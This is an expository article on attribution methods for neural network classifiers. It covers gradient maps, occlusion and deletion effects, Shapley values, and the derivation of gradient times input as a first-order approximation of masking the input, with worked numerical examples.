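# Attribution by masking the input, and gradient times input as its first-order approximation

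## Classifiers, gradients and the question of attribution

Attribution in machine learning means estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns in a row of a table. Researchers apply it mostly to neural networks, which produce answers without explaining them. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, traces the difficulty to two features of deep networks. Their layers form a long computation that is hard to follow, and their inputs are tiny elements, such as single pixels, that mean little by themselves. A simple formula that predicts illness from age, heart rate and weight has neither problem, because the formula shows each variable's role directly. A network has to be analyzed after training to find the role of each input.

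### Scores and probabilities

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number for each class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A sentence becomes such a list when each word is replaced with a word vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the word.

The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, illustrate this with an image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes, cat, dog and ship. For each class, the classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The dog's score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. Other weights and constants give the cat −96.8 and the ship 60.75, so the answer is "dog". (The slide has 61.95 for the ship, which is the sum before adding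 the constant of −1.2.) A deep network also computes a score for each class from the pixels, but its formula is far longer.

These outputs are scores. Write $f_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on the input $x$, or just $f(x)$ when only one class is in question. A score can be any number at all, so it is plainly not a probability. To get probabilities, most classifiers pass their scores through a last step, the softmax function:

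$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_i e^{f_i}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

An explanation must therefore target either the score or the probability, and the choice matters. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that a class's probability changes with its own score at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is about 0.001 when the probability is 0.999. When the classifier is nearly certain, small changes to the image barely change the probability, so an explanation based on those changes shrinks toward zero. An explanation based on the score avoids this problem because the score does not flatten as the classifier becomes more certain.

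Another objection to using probabilities comes from image synthesis. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) synthesised images typical of a class by adjusting pixels to raise the output for that class. They used the class's score because a probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. When they tried the probability instead, the images were worse. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports the same result, but adds that optimising through softmax may simply be harder.

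Scores have their own weakness, because adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score of a network leaves its probabilities and decisions unchanged but changes the slope of each score by the slope of $g$, where $g$ can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual scores and their slopes are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas make much the same argument and recommend probabilities for most purposes, except with methods that are badly affected by the flatness of probabilities near certainty.

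This is mathematically correct, but it only shows what could happen. Ordinary training does not seem to produce wild choices of $g$, and Srinivas and Fleuret themselves find it puzzling that the slopes of standard networks look so orderly. Explaining the difference between two scores, such as dog minus cat, also avoids the problem because $g$ cancels. Much of the work in this area still uses single scores.

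### Gradients and the first-order approximation

The "slope" in all this is a derivative. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of how computers calculate derivatives, has a worked example small enough to serve as a toy score with two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$$

At the point $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$, its value is 11.652. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 5.5, so a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output by 5.5 times as much. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1.716. The gradient, (5.5, 1.716), is the list of these derivatives, one per input.

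With the value and the gradient at one point in hand, one can guess the value at other points by pretending that the slopes stay constant. That guess is the first-order Taylor approximation:

$$f(x + \Delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta_i$$

If both inputs increase by 0.1, the approximation gives 11.652 + 0.550 + 0.172 = 12.374, very close to the true value of 12.378. If $x_1$ stays fixed and $x_2$ drops from 5 to 0, the approximation gives a fall of 5 × 1.716 = 8.58, but the function falls by 10.96. The slope changes along the way, and we can't determine how from its value at the starting point. If the function were linear (a weighted sum plus a constant, like the four-pixel classifier), the slopes would never change and the approximation would be exact at any distance.

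For an image classifier the gradient has thousands of entries, and backpropagation computes them all in one backward sweep, however many there are. Changing one input slightly at a time would take an extra run of the classifier for each input. Backpropagation first evaluates the function as usual and keeps the intermediate results, here $\ln x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $\sin x_2$. It then works backwards from the output, and each step needs only the derivative of one elementary operation. The input $x_2$ affects the output through the product, with slope $x_1 = 2$, and through the sine, with slope $-\cos 5 \approx -0.284$, so its derivative is 1.716. For $x_1$, the logarithm contributes 1/2 and the product contributes 5, so its derivative is 5.5.

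According to the survey, computing the gradient this way always takes less than six times as many operations as one ordinary evaluation, and typically two or three times as many. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four or five as the usual figure. All of these figures are small compared with the thousands of runs the alternative requires. The procedure needs more memory, however, because the intermediate results have to stay available until the backward sweep reaches them. Engineers use it mainly to train networks, by computing derivatives with respect to the network's weights. For attribution, the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are with respect to the input.

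### Which parts of this input produced this score?

An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of an input contributed to the score. An attribution map arranges these numbers in the shape of the input, with one at each pixel's position or under each word. The question of how much each part contributed is about one input and one score, and it is easy to confuse with two other questions people ask about classifiers.

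One question is what the classifier has learned in general. The synthetic images of Simonyan and colleagues help answer it, because an image with a high "dog" score gives some idea of what raises that score, without reference to any particular photograph. *Feature Visualization* makes the same distinction between finding what a network responds to and finding which part of a given example was responsible for its response.

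The features that matter most to a classifier overall can differ from those that matter for a single input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, use an artificial data set in which one class fills a triangle. The horizontal and vertical coordinates matter equally over the whole data set, but only one of them matters for a point near the triangle's horizontal or vertical edge. Their real-data example is a classifier trained on Fisher's iris measurements to separate *versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*. Petal length and width were the most important measurements overall. The explanation for a *setosa* flower was that its petals were smaller than those of *versicolor*, and for a *virginica* flower that they were larger. Saying only that petal size matters to the classifier leaves out this difference.

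Attribution does not address whether the classifier's answer is right. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of an octopus that a well-known image network classified as an eel, with a probability of 70%. A correct attribution of the eel score would list the pixels that produced it, however poor the evidence for an eel. In one test by Baehrens and colleagues, a single outlier in the training data distorts the classifier, and the explanations of nearby points change accordingly. They regard this as the proper behaviour, because the explanation is of the model, including its mistakes.

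As a result, an attribution method can't be judged by comparing its output with labels, as a classifier can. The same textbook chapter has a picture of a bowl of ramen that the network correctly classified as a soup bowl. One method's map highlighted the eggs and the area around the chopsticks, while another's highlighted an egg and the upper part of the bowl. A person looking at the picture can't tell which map describes the network correctly, because they can see only what *would* be good evidence for a soup bowl. So it helps to start from a definition and to know exactly what quantity a method computes before asking whether its map looks sensible.

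### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues gave an early and influential answer in the same 2013 paper, though Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation and applied it to drug discovery. Simonyan's group used a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, which they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

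*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* starts from a linear score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ shows how important the corresponding pixel is. A deep network's score is far from linear, but near a given image $x_0$ the first-order Taylor approximation replaces it with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score at $x_0$. The paper uses the size of these derivatives as the measure of importance. The method runs the image through the network and backpropagates from the score of the chosen class to the pixels. One backward pass is enough for the whole image. The method then takes the absolute values of the derivatives and, for a colour pixel, which has three, keeps the largest. The paper calls the result a saliency map, but "gradient map" is a plainer name because it contains only derivatives.

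Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps had anything to do with the objects in the pictures by using them to locate those objects. For each image, they took the pixels with the top 5% of values as a sample of the object and those with the lowest 30% as a sample of the background. A standard colour-based segmentation program assigned the remaining pixels, and they drew a box around the resulting object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The result is better than it sounds, because the network was trained only on class labels, without boxes, and the group's entry from the year before, which did use boxes, had an error of 50.0%. The maps clearly carry information about where objects are. The result is weaker evidence that they show what the network used, because the boxes also depended on the segmentation program, and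 a map could highlight the right area without showing which details in it affected the network's output.

The gradient map measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel. If the derivative at a pixel is 3, raising that pixel's value by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.003. Simonyan and colleagues interpret large values as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. These pixels can differ from the ones the classifier relied on.

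Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points lying side by side. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to another, so only the horizontal coordinate affects the class. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster. The gradient is zero at that peak, so it assigns no importance to the horizontal coordinate. The paper suggests using second derivatives instead, which show that the horizontal direction matters, but not whether to move left or right to leave the class. Second derivatives also fail where the function is flat over a whole region, because they are zero there too.

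Gradient maps of real photographs also tend to be diffuse. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) show examples with strong responses where nothing is evidently relevant. Vedaldi also co-wrote the 2013 paper, so this is partly self-criticism. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the problem to the kind of change the gradient considers. A Taylor approximation in the pixel values covers arbitrary small displacements of the image, in which any pixel may go up or down, alone or with others. In a linear classifier, such a displacement has the same effect whatever the starting image, so the gradient map does not depend on the image at all. They argue that neural networks have the same problem to a lesser degree.

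An attribution predicts how the output will respond when the input varies, so its meaning depends largely on how the input is varied. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) formalized this idea in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by showing that eight common attribution methods all fit a linear function to the classifier around the given input. The eight include the gradient map and occlusion, which covers up parts of the input and records how the output changes. The methods differ in the set of changes over which the linear function has to fit and in how they measure the misfit.

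Han and colleagues also proved that for any linear explanation that fits well over one set of changes, there is another set over which its worst error is at least as large as the worst error that the best linear function makes over all inputs. If the classifier is itself linear, this bound is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. They therefore consider it futile to ask for the best explanation without first specifying the set of changes.

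Fong and Vedaldi argue that the natural way to find which regions of a photograph a classifier used is to delete a region and see how the score changes. The effect of making a pixel a thousandth brighter is of little interest for this purpose.

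## Attribution defined by deleting part of the input

An image network with inputs for 224 by 224 pixels needs a value for every pixel, so nobody can run it with a region simply absent. Deleting a region means overwriting it. The replacement is the baseline, written $b$, which may be zero, an average colour or a blurred copy of the picture. Let $R$ be the region, and let $x_{R \leftarrow b}$ be the input with baseline values in $R$ and the original values everywhere else. The deletion effect of $R$ is

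$$D(R) = f(x) - f(x_{R \leftarrow b})$$

A region is evidence for the class if deleting it lowers the score (a positive effect), and evidence against the class if deleting it raises the score (a negative effect). The region can be any set of inputs, such as one pixel, a square of pixels, a word or a column of a table.

For the earlier toy function, $\ln x_1 + x_1x_2 - \sin x_2$ at the point (2, 5), we saw that setting $x_2$ to a baseline of zero lowers the output by 10.96. Zero can't be the baseline for $x_1$, because $\ln 0$ is undefined. With a baseline of 1 for $x_1$, the output falls from 11.65 to 5.96, so the deletion effect is 5.69. The function must be defined at the baseline, and the deletion effect is always relative to that baseline.

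Occlusion deletes one region of the input at a time, measures the effect of each deletion, and arranges the effects in a map. It only requires running the classifier on altered inputs, not derivatives or access to the classifier's internals. It therefore works on decision trees and other models whose gradients are useless.

### Grey squares and erased words

Attribution by deletion predates its use on images. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed EXPLAIN, a method for explaining individual predictions. They defined the contribution of a feature's value as the model's prediction minus its average prediction when that feature takes other values. This measures the effect of deleting the value, using an average over many replacements instead of a single baseline.

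In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied deletion to photographs. They had trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and wanted to know whether it located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture, ran the network at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class.

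One of their three examples shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The network's top prediction was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face but not the ball. In a picture of a car, covering the wheel had the largest effect. In a picture with several objects, covering the dog lowered the probability of the correct class.

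Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network clearly locates objects. Three pictures are weak evidence for a claim about a whole network, and a drop in the output when the object is deleted doesn't rule out that the surroundings matter too. The car and the last picture better support the narrower point that a strong response inside a network is a poor guide to what its answer depends on, which deletion measures directly. Zeiler and Fergus also identified the group of units in the fifth layer that responded most strongly to each picture. For the car, that group responded to the text on the bodywork, and for the last picture it responded to people's faces. In both cases, deleting a different region changed the output most.

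For text, Li and colleagues developed the same idea in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). They erased words, phrases, single dimensions of the word vectors or units inside the network, and measured how the log-probability of the correct label changed. They also looked for erasures that improved the prediction, because these reveal parts that the model wrongly relies on. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a review of methods for text and other sequences, gives their formula for the importance of a dimension $d$ over a collection $E$ of examples:

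$$I(d) = \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E}\left(1 - \frac{L_d(e)}{L(e)}\right)$$

Here $L(e)$ is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the correct label of example $e$, and $L_d(e)$ is the same quantity after setting dimension $d$ to zero. $L$ grows as the correct label becomes less likely, so erasures that make the correct label less likely contribute negative terms. Each term is a relative change, so examples on which the model was already confident can dominate the average. An erasure that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 contributes −9.5, while one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05 contributes only −3.3, although the drop in probability is much larger.

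The average over $E$ also makes this a measure of what matters to the model in general. An attribution for one sentence would be the plain difference for that sentence, which is a deletion effect with the log-probability in place of the score.

### Choosing the regions

The definition gives a number for any region, but someone has to choose the regions, and the map depends heavily on that choice. A sensible region often contains several input values. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set all three colour values of a pixel to zero together. In their classifiers of film reviews, each word was a vector of 32 numbers, and they set all 32 to zero at once. Few people want to know the effect of deleting only the red value of a pixel or the ninth number of a word vector.

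The size of the masked region matters even more. Ancona and colleagues covered the same photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the main subject stood out in the map only when the squares were large. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, similarly found that larger squares produced a larger area of positive evidence around the flame in a picture that a network classified as a matchstick with probability 0.535.

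Part of this growth is geometric, since a larger square reaches the flame from farther away. The rest comes from the network. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* that an object with one pixel missing is still easy to recognise, so single pixels tend to have tiny effects even where the object as a whole is decisive. But according to the Alan Turing Institute's reference page *Occlusion Sensitivity*, a large square can cover several relevant regions at once, and then the map can't separate them.

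Each map correctly shows the effects of deleting squares of one size, but deleting regions of another size has different effects. Readers therefore need to know the size of the square to interpret a map. Bansal and colleagues tested seven attribution methods and found that average accuracy over a data set did not reveal how much individual maps changed with settings like this one.

The shape of the region is also a choice. In the supplement to their 2017 paper, Fong and Vedaldi tried discs 35 pixels across with blurred edges, as well as hard-edged squares. They expected soft edges to create fewer artefacts, which are changes in the output caused by the patch itself rather than by the loss of what it covers.

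### Overlapping windows

The stride is the number of pixels by which the square moves between runs. If the stride is smaller than the square's width, the squares overlap and each pixel belongs to several of them. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, gives each pixel the average effect of all the squares that contain it. Its default stride is 1 and its default baseline is zero. Captum does not allow a stride larger than the square's width, because some pixels would then lie in no square.

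Averaging makes the map smoother, but it also spreads credit to the neighbours of important pixels. Take a row of seven pixels and a score equal to the value of the middle pixel, which is 6. The other six pixels have no influence on the score. A window three pixels wide, moving one pixel at a time, has five positions, and the three that cover the middle pixel each have an effect of 6. Captum's rule then gives the seven pixels

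$$0,\; 3,\; 4,\; 6,\; 4,\; 3,\; 0$$

The peak is in the right place, but four pixels that the classifier ignores receive positive attributions. The attributions add up to 20, although the score is 6. Deleting one pixel at a time would have given 6 for the middle pixel and zero for the others. A small detail can therefore produce a broad bright area in an occlusion map, and the width of that area depends on the window.

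### Score or probability

Zeiler and Fergus measured the probability of the correct class, as did Bansal and colleagues. Fong and Vedaldi measured the score. Captum lets the user supply the function to explain. Probabilities flatten near certainty, which distorts deletion effects, though less than it distorts gradients.

Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives one a score of 10 and the other a score of 0. Deleting one patch of the input lowers the first class's score from 10 to 5, and deleting another lowers it from 10 to 0. The second drop in score is twice the first. The corresponding drops in probability are 0.0066 and 0.5, so the second is 75 times the first. A map of the drops in probability would show the second patch as bright and almost nothing at the first, although deleting the first patch removes half the margin over the rival class.

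A class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, so part of the drop in the Pomeranian's probability may come from a higher score for the tennis ball. The probability may be the right quantity for finding out what would change the final answer, but the score is better for finding out what supported "pomeranian".

### How many runs a map takes

Every region needs its own run of the classifier, plus one run for the intact input. Captum computes the number of window positions along each side as

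$$\left\lceil \frac{\text{side} - \text{window}}{\text{stride}} \right\rceil + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives the following numbers of runs.

| Region | Stride | Runs with a region deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 pixel | 1 | 50,176 |
| 35 × 35 square | 1 | 36,100 |
| 35 × 35 square | 8 | 625 |
| 16 × 16 square | 16 | 196 |

The amount of computation depends far more on the stride than on the size of the square. At Captum's default stride of 1, a map made with large squares takes nearly as much computation as one made with single pixels. Fong and Vedaldi used 35 by 35 pixel squares with a stride of 8, which gave 784 masks in a 28 by 28 grid. That is consistent with placing a square at every eighth pixel and letting some squares run over the edge of the picture. Batching the altered images saves time but doesn't reduce the number the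 network has to process.

These figures also assume one replacement per region. Averaging over many replacements, as in EXPLAIN, multiplies the figures. Ancona and colleagues mention one method of this kind that can take hours for a single image.

### Redundant and joint evidence

Even with unlimited computing time, deletion effects can be hard to interpret as shares of the score, as two small functions show. In both, $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the baseline is zero.

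In the first function, either input is enough:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The score is 1. Deleting $x_1$ leaves $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so its deletion effect is zero, and the same holds for $x_2$. Deleting both lowers the score to 0. The evidence is redundant, so the map is blank even though the two inputs together account for the entire score. A photograph with two dogs can behave this way, because when one dog is covered, the other still supports the answer "dog". The R package description *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* warns that EXPLAIN, which the package includes, is fast but might miss explanations that the model expresses redundantly.

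If both inputs are necessary, the error goes the other way:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$$

The score is again 1, but now deleting either input lowers it to 0. Each deletion effect is 1, so the effects add up to twice the score. The score depends on both inputs together, roughly as the favourable meaning of "not bad" depends on both words.

All four deletion effects exactly predict how the score changes when one part is removed. They fail only as a way to divide the score among the parts. Such a division should usually satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the score of the input minus the score of the baseline. That difference is 1 here, but the deletion effects sum to 0 in one case and 2 in the other.

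In the redundant case, no pair of attributions $a_1$ and $a_2$ can predict the effect of every possible deletion. Predicting the effect of deleting each input alone requires $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 0$, but predicting the effect of deleting both requires $a_1 + a_2 = 1$. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that a list with one number per input can predict the effects of deleting every subset only if the classifier is linear, or behaves linearly on the task.

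They also measured how well the effects of single deletions add up in trained networks. For a given number $n$, they picked 100 random sets of $n$ inputs from an image or a review, deleted each set, and computed the correlation between the resulting drop in the output and the sum of the single deletion effects. They averaged this correlation over about a thousand examples from each data set. For sets of one, the correlation is perfect by construction. It fell as the sets grew, though in simple models it stayed fairly high up to medium-sized sets, and in a very shallow classifier of film reviews it was close to perfect at nearly every size. Adding up single effects is therefore reasonable for some models and poor for others. Because the random pixels were scattered over each image, the test does not directly show how well single effects add up over a compact object, where neighbouring pixels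 carry much of the same information.

Searching for groups directly would avoid the problem in principle. Li and colleagues did this for text, using reinforcement learning to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. For images, the number of groups is unmanageable even when the groups are small. A 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and hiding an object such as a dog requires masking far more than two pixels.

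### Keeping only one part

Instead of deleting a part, one can delete everything else. The keep-only effect of $R$ is the score with the original values in $R$ and the baseline everywhere else, minus the score of the baseline alone:

$$K(R) = f(b_{R \leftarrow x}) - f(b)$$

Deleting a part tests whether the classifier's score depends on it when everything else is present. Keeping only that part tests whether it is enough on its own. The two tests give opposite results on the two small functions. When the evidence is redundant, either input alone brings the score to 1, so each input has a keep-only effect of 1 and a deletion effect of 0. When the evidence is joint, neither input alone raises the score, so each has a keep-only effect of 0 and a deletion effect of 1.

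Computing both effects therefore distinguishes cases that either one alone would misrepresent. If a region has a small deletion effect and a large keep-only effect, other parts of the input can replace it. If it has a large deletion effect and a small keep-only effect, it works only together with other parts. Computing both requires one more run per region and is less common than one might expect.

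When only one part is kept, almost the whole input is baseline. A photograph with a small grey square missing still resembles the pictures the network was trained on, but the network may respond erratically to a small square of photograph on a grey field, which does not. Fong and Vedaldi optimised masks for both aims and judged by eye, on a handful of examples, that the deletion masks gave better maps. They also found numerical instability in a few of the masks for preserving the score. Their explanation is that there is always some positive evidence to delete, whereas in a difficult picture whose score is already low, it can be hard to raise the score by masking without introducing artefacts. Their comparison is about which maps look better and doesn't settle which question is worth asking.

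### Averaging over all subsets

Deleting a part of the input measures its effect when all the other parts are present, and keeping only that part measures its effect when they are all absent. Shapley values average the part's effect over these two cases and all the subsets in between. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the parts of the input are the players and the score is the payoff.

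Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that classifies attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions, give the formula. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the score when the parts in $S$ have their original values and all others have the baseline. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

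The bracket is the change in the score when part $i$ is restored after the parts in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all $d$ parts. So the Shapley value of part $i$ is the change in the score when $i$ is restored, averaged over all orders in which the parts can be restored one by one from the baseline.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. In the redundant case, the first input added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second has no effect. In the joint case, the first has no effect and the second raises the score from 0 to 1. In both cases, each input contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each Shapley value is one half.

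| | Deletion effects | Keep-only effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Joint, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

The Shapley values sum to the score in both cases, as they always do, because the changes along any order add up to the full difference in score between the input and the baseline. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with this property and three others: interchangeable parts get equal values, a part that never changes the payoff gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the values for each game.

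The table also shows a drawback of Shapley values. They are identical for the two functions, even though deleting an input changes nothing in one and wipes out the score in the other. Somebody who sees one half and one half can't tell which would happen. With two parts, the Shapley value is the mean of the deletion effect and the keep-only effect, and averaging discards the difference between them. Shapley values are clearly better for dividing the score fairly, but they are worse for predicting what a deletion does, because the deletion effects are correct by definition.

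### Occlusion as a Shapley estimate

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a "single-coalition Shapley estimate", where a coalition is a set of parts that are present. Occlusion computes only the Shapley term in which all the other parts are present, which has a weight of $1/d$ for $d$ parts. If an image consists of 196 patches, the effect of deleting a patch has a weight of 1/196 in its Shapley value, and the effect of keeping only that patch has the same weight. The remaining 99% of the weight falls on intermediate subsets, which occlusion doesn't evaluate.

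They also claim, incorrectly, that the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside, and biased otherwise. Their own running example contradicts the first part. For the function $x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, they correctly give Shapley values of one half each, but the deletion effects are 1 each. These numbers depend only on the function, the input and the baseline, so the error of one half remains even if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent in the data. The second part fails for the function $x_1 + x_2$ with the same input and baseline, where the deletion effects and Shapley values are all 1 even if the two inputs are always equal in the data.

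Perhaps Sarpong and Commey had another version of the Shapley value in mind, in which absent parts take random values from the data. That does not rescue the claim. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and that each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average of $x_1x_2$ is then 1/4 with neither input known, 1/2 with one of them known to be 1, and 1 with both. The Shapley value of each input is

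$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac38$$

and its deletion effect is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. The inputs are independent, and the two measures still disagree.

Occlusion gives a patch's exact Shapley value if the classifier's score is a function of the patch plus a separate function of everything else, because the patch then has the same effect whatever else is present. Both functions can be nonlinear. Independence in the data instead determines whether averaging an absent feature over all its values in the data gives the same result as averaging only over values that fit the features still present. Sarpong and Commey treat this question correctly elsewhere in the survey.

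### The cost of the average

The exact calculation needs a run for every subset, and $d$ parts have $2^d$ subsets. Twenty parts take about a million runs, and Sarpong and Commey regard the calculation as generally infeasible for more than twenty. An input of 196 patches would take about $10^{59}$ runs.

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications Using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses sampling to avoid scoring exponentially many masked inputs. The simplest scheme restores the parts of the input one at a time in random orders and averages the change in score from restoring each part. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, a popular alternative, fits a linear function to the scores of randomly masked inputs. It weights these inputs so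 that a fit to all possible masks would return the exact Shapley values.

Sampled Shapley values still require many model runs. Each order of 196 patches needs 195 new runs, since the scores of the full input and the baseline are the same for all orders. A thousand orders therefore take about 195,000 runs for one photograph, nearly four times as many as deleting every pixel separately and about a thousand times as many as deleting each patch once.

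## From deletion to gradient times input

Deleting 196 patches one at a time takes 196 runs of the classifier. One backward pass can estimate all 196 effects at once, as well as the effect of deleting any single pixel or other region. Deletion is all-or-nothing, so to get these estimates we have to replace it with a continuous change, with respect to which we can differentiate the classifier's output.

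### Deletion as a mask

Give every input value $x_i$ a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. A mask value of 1 keeps the input, 0 replaces it with the baseline, and anything in between mixes the two. At position $i$ the classifier then receives $b_i + m_i(x_i - b_i)$, and its score becomes a function of the mask:

$$g(m) = f\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. When every mask value is 1, $g$ equals $f(x)$, the score of the intact input. When the mask is 0 inside a region $R$ and 1 elsewhere, $g$ equals the score after deleting $R$. The deletion effect $D(R)$ is the difference between these two values of $g$.

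Now lower one mask value slightly, from 1 to $1 - \varepsilon$. The classifier's input at position $i$ moves by $\varepsilon(x_i - b_i)$ towards the baseline, and the score falls by about that distance times its slope. This is the chain rule, and it gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m=1} = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

with the slope of $f$ taken at the original input $x$. The right-hand side is gradient times input. The first factor is the distance the input has to travel to be deleted, and the second is the change in score per unit of distance. Measuring pixels from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 makes every derivative 255 times larger and every distance 255 times smaller, so the product stays the same. A gradient map has no such protection.

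Fong and Vedaldi give this derivation in one line, using a baseline of zero, which gives $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. For a linear classifier, the gradient map is the same for every image, so they propose multiplying it by $x$ to make it depend on the image.

Deleting the region $R$ lowers each mask value in it by 1. If the slopes at $m = 1$ held all the way down, the score would fall by

$$\hat{D}(R) = \sum_{i \in R} (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

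This is the first-order approximation of the deletion effect. For the toy function $\ln x_1 + x_1x_2 - \sin x_2$ at (2, 5), it gives 5.5 for replacing $x_1$ with 1, close to the true effect of 5.69. For replacing $x_2$ with 0, its estimate is well below the true effect.

After the backward pass, estimating the effect of masking any group of pixels takes only addition. Occlusion would need a separate run of the model for each of the 36,100 positions of a sliding 35 by 35 square, while gradient times input needs only a sum for each. Even estimating the effect of all 1.26 billion pairs of pixels in a photograph is feasible. However, the estimate for a pair is always the sum of the estimates for its two pixels, so it can't show that they are redundant or work only together.

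### One mask value for a whole pixel

Fong and Vedaldi use one mask value for all three colour values of a pixel. Lowering it moves the red, green and blue values towards the baseline together, and the three resulting changes in the score add up:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_u} = \sum_{c \in \{\text{red, green, blue}\}} (x_{u,c} - b_{u,c})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{u,c}}$$

Suppose a pixel has the values 200, 100 and 50, the slopes are 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03, and the baseline is black. The products are 2, −2 and 1.5, so the estimated effect of blacking out the pixel is their sum, 1.5. Taking absolute values before adding would give 5.5, which does not estimate the effect of deleting the pixel.

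The gradient map has no comparable argument behind it, so there is no obvious way to combine the three derivatives. Simonyan's group kept the largest absolute value. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) describes their rule the same way, but *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the square root of the sum of squares.

The same reasoning applies to text. If a word is represented by a vector of 32 numbers, its attribution is the sum of 32 products. In models of DNA, each position usually has four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. With a baseline of zero, three of the four products are zero, and the attribution of a position is the derivative with respect to the entry for the letter that is present.

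### Two earlier routes to the same formula

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the product of gradient and input to get better-looking maps, not to approximate masking. They trained a network on 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, compared the plain gradient with the gradient multiplied by the image, and judged the second map substantially better. In the same sentence, they noted that the product is a first-order estimate of the change in output when the input goes to zero, so the deletion interpretation dates from the method's introduction.

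However, sharpness is poor evidence. If the gradient were the same at every pixel, multiplying it by the image would return the original sharp photograph, which contains no information about the classifier. Ancona and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the sharpness of the original picture. They argue that a better reason to multiply is that it turns a measure of sensitivity into a measure of a feature's effect relative to a baseline. The mask derivation makes this justification precise.

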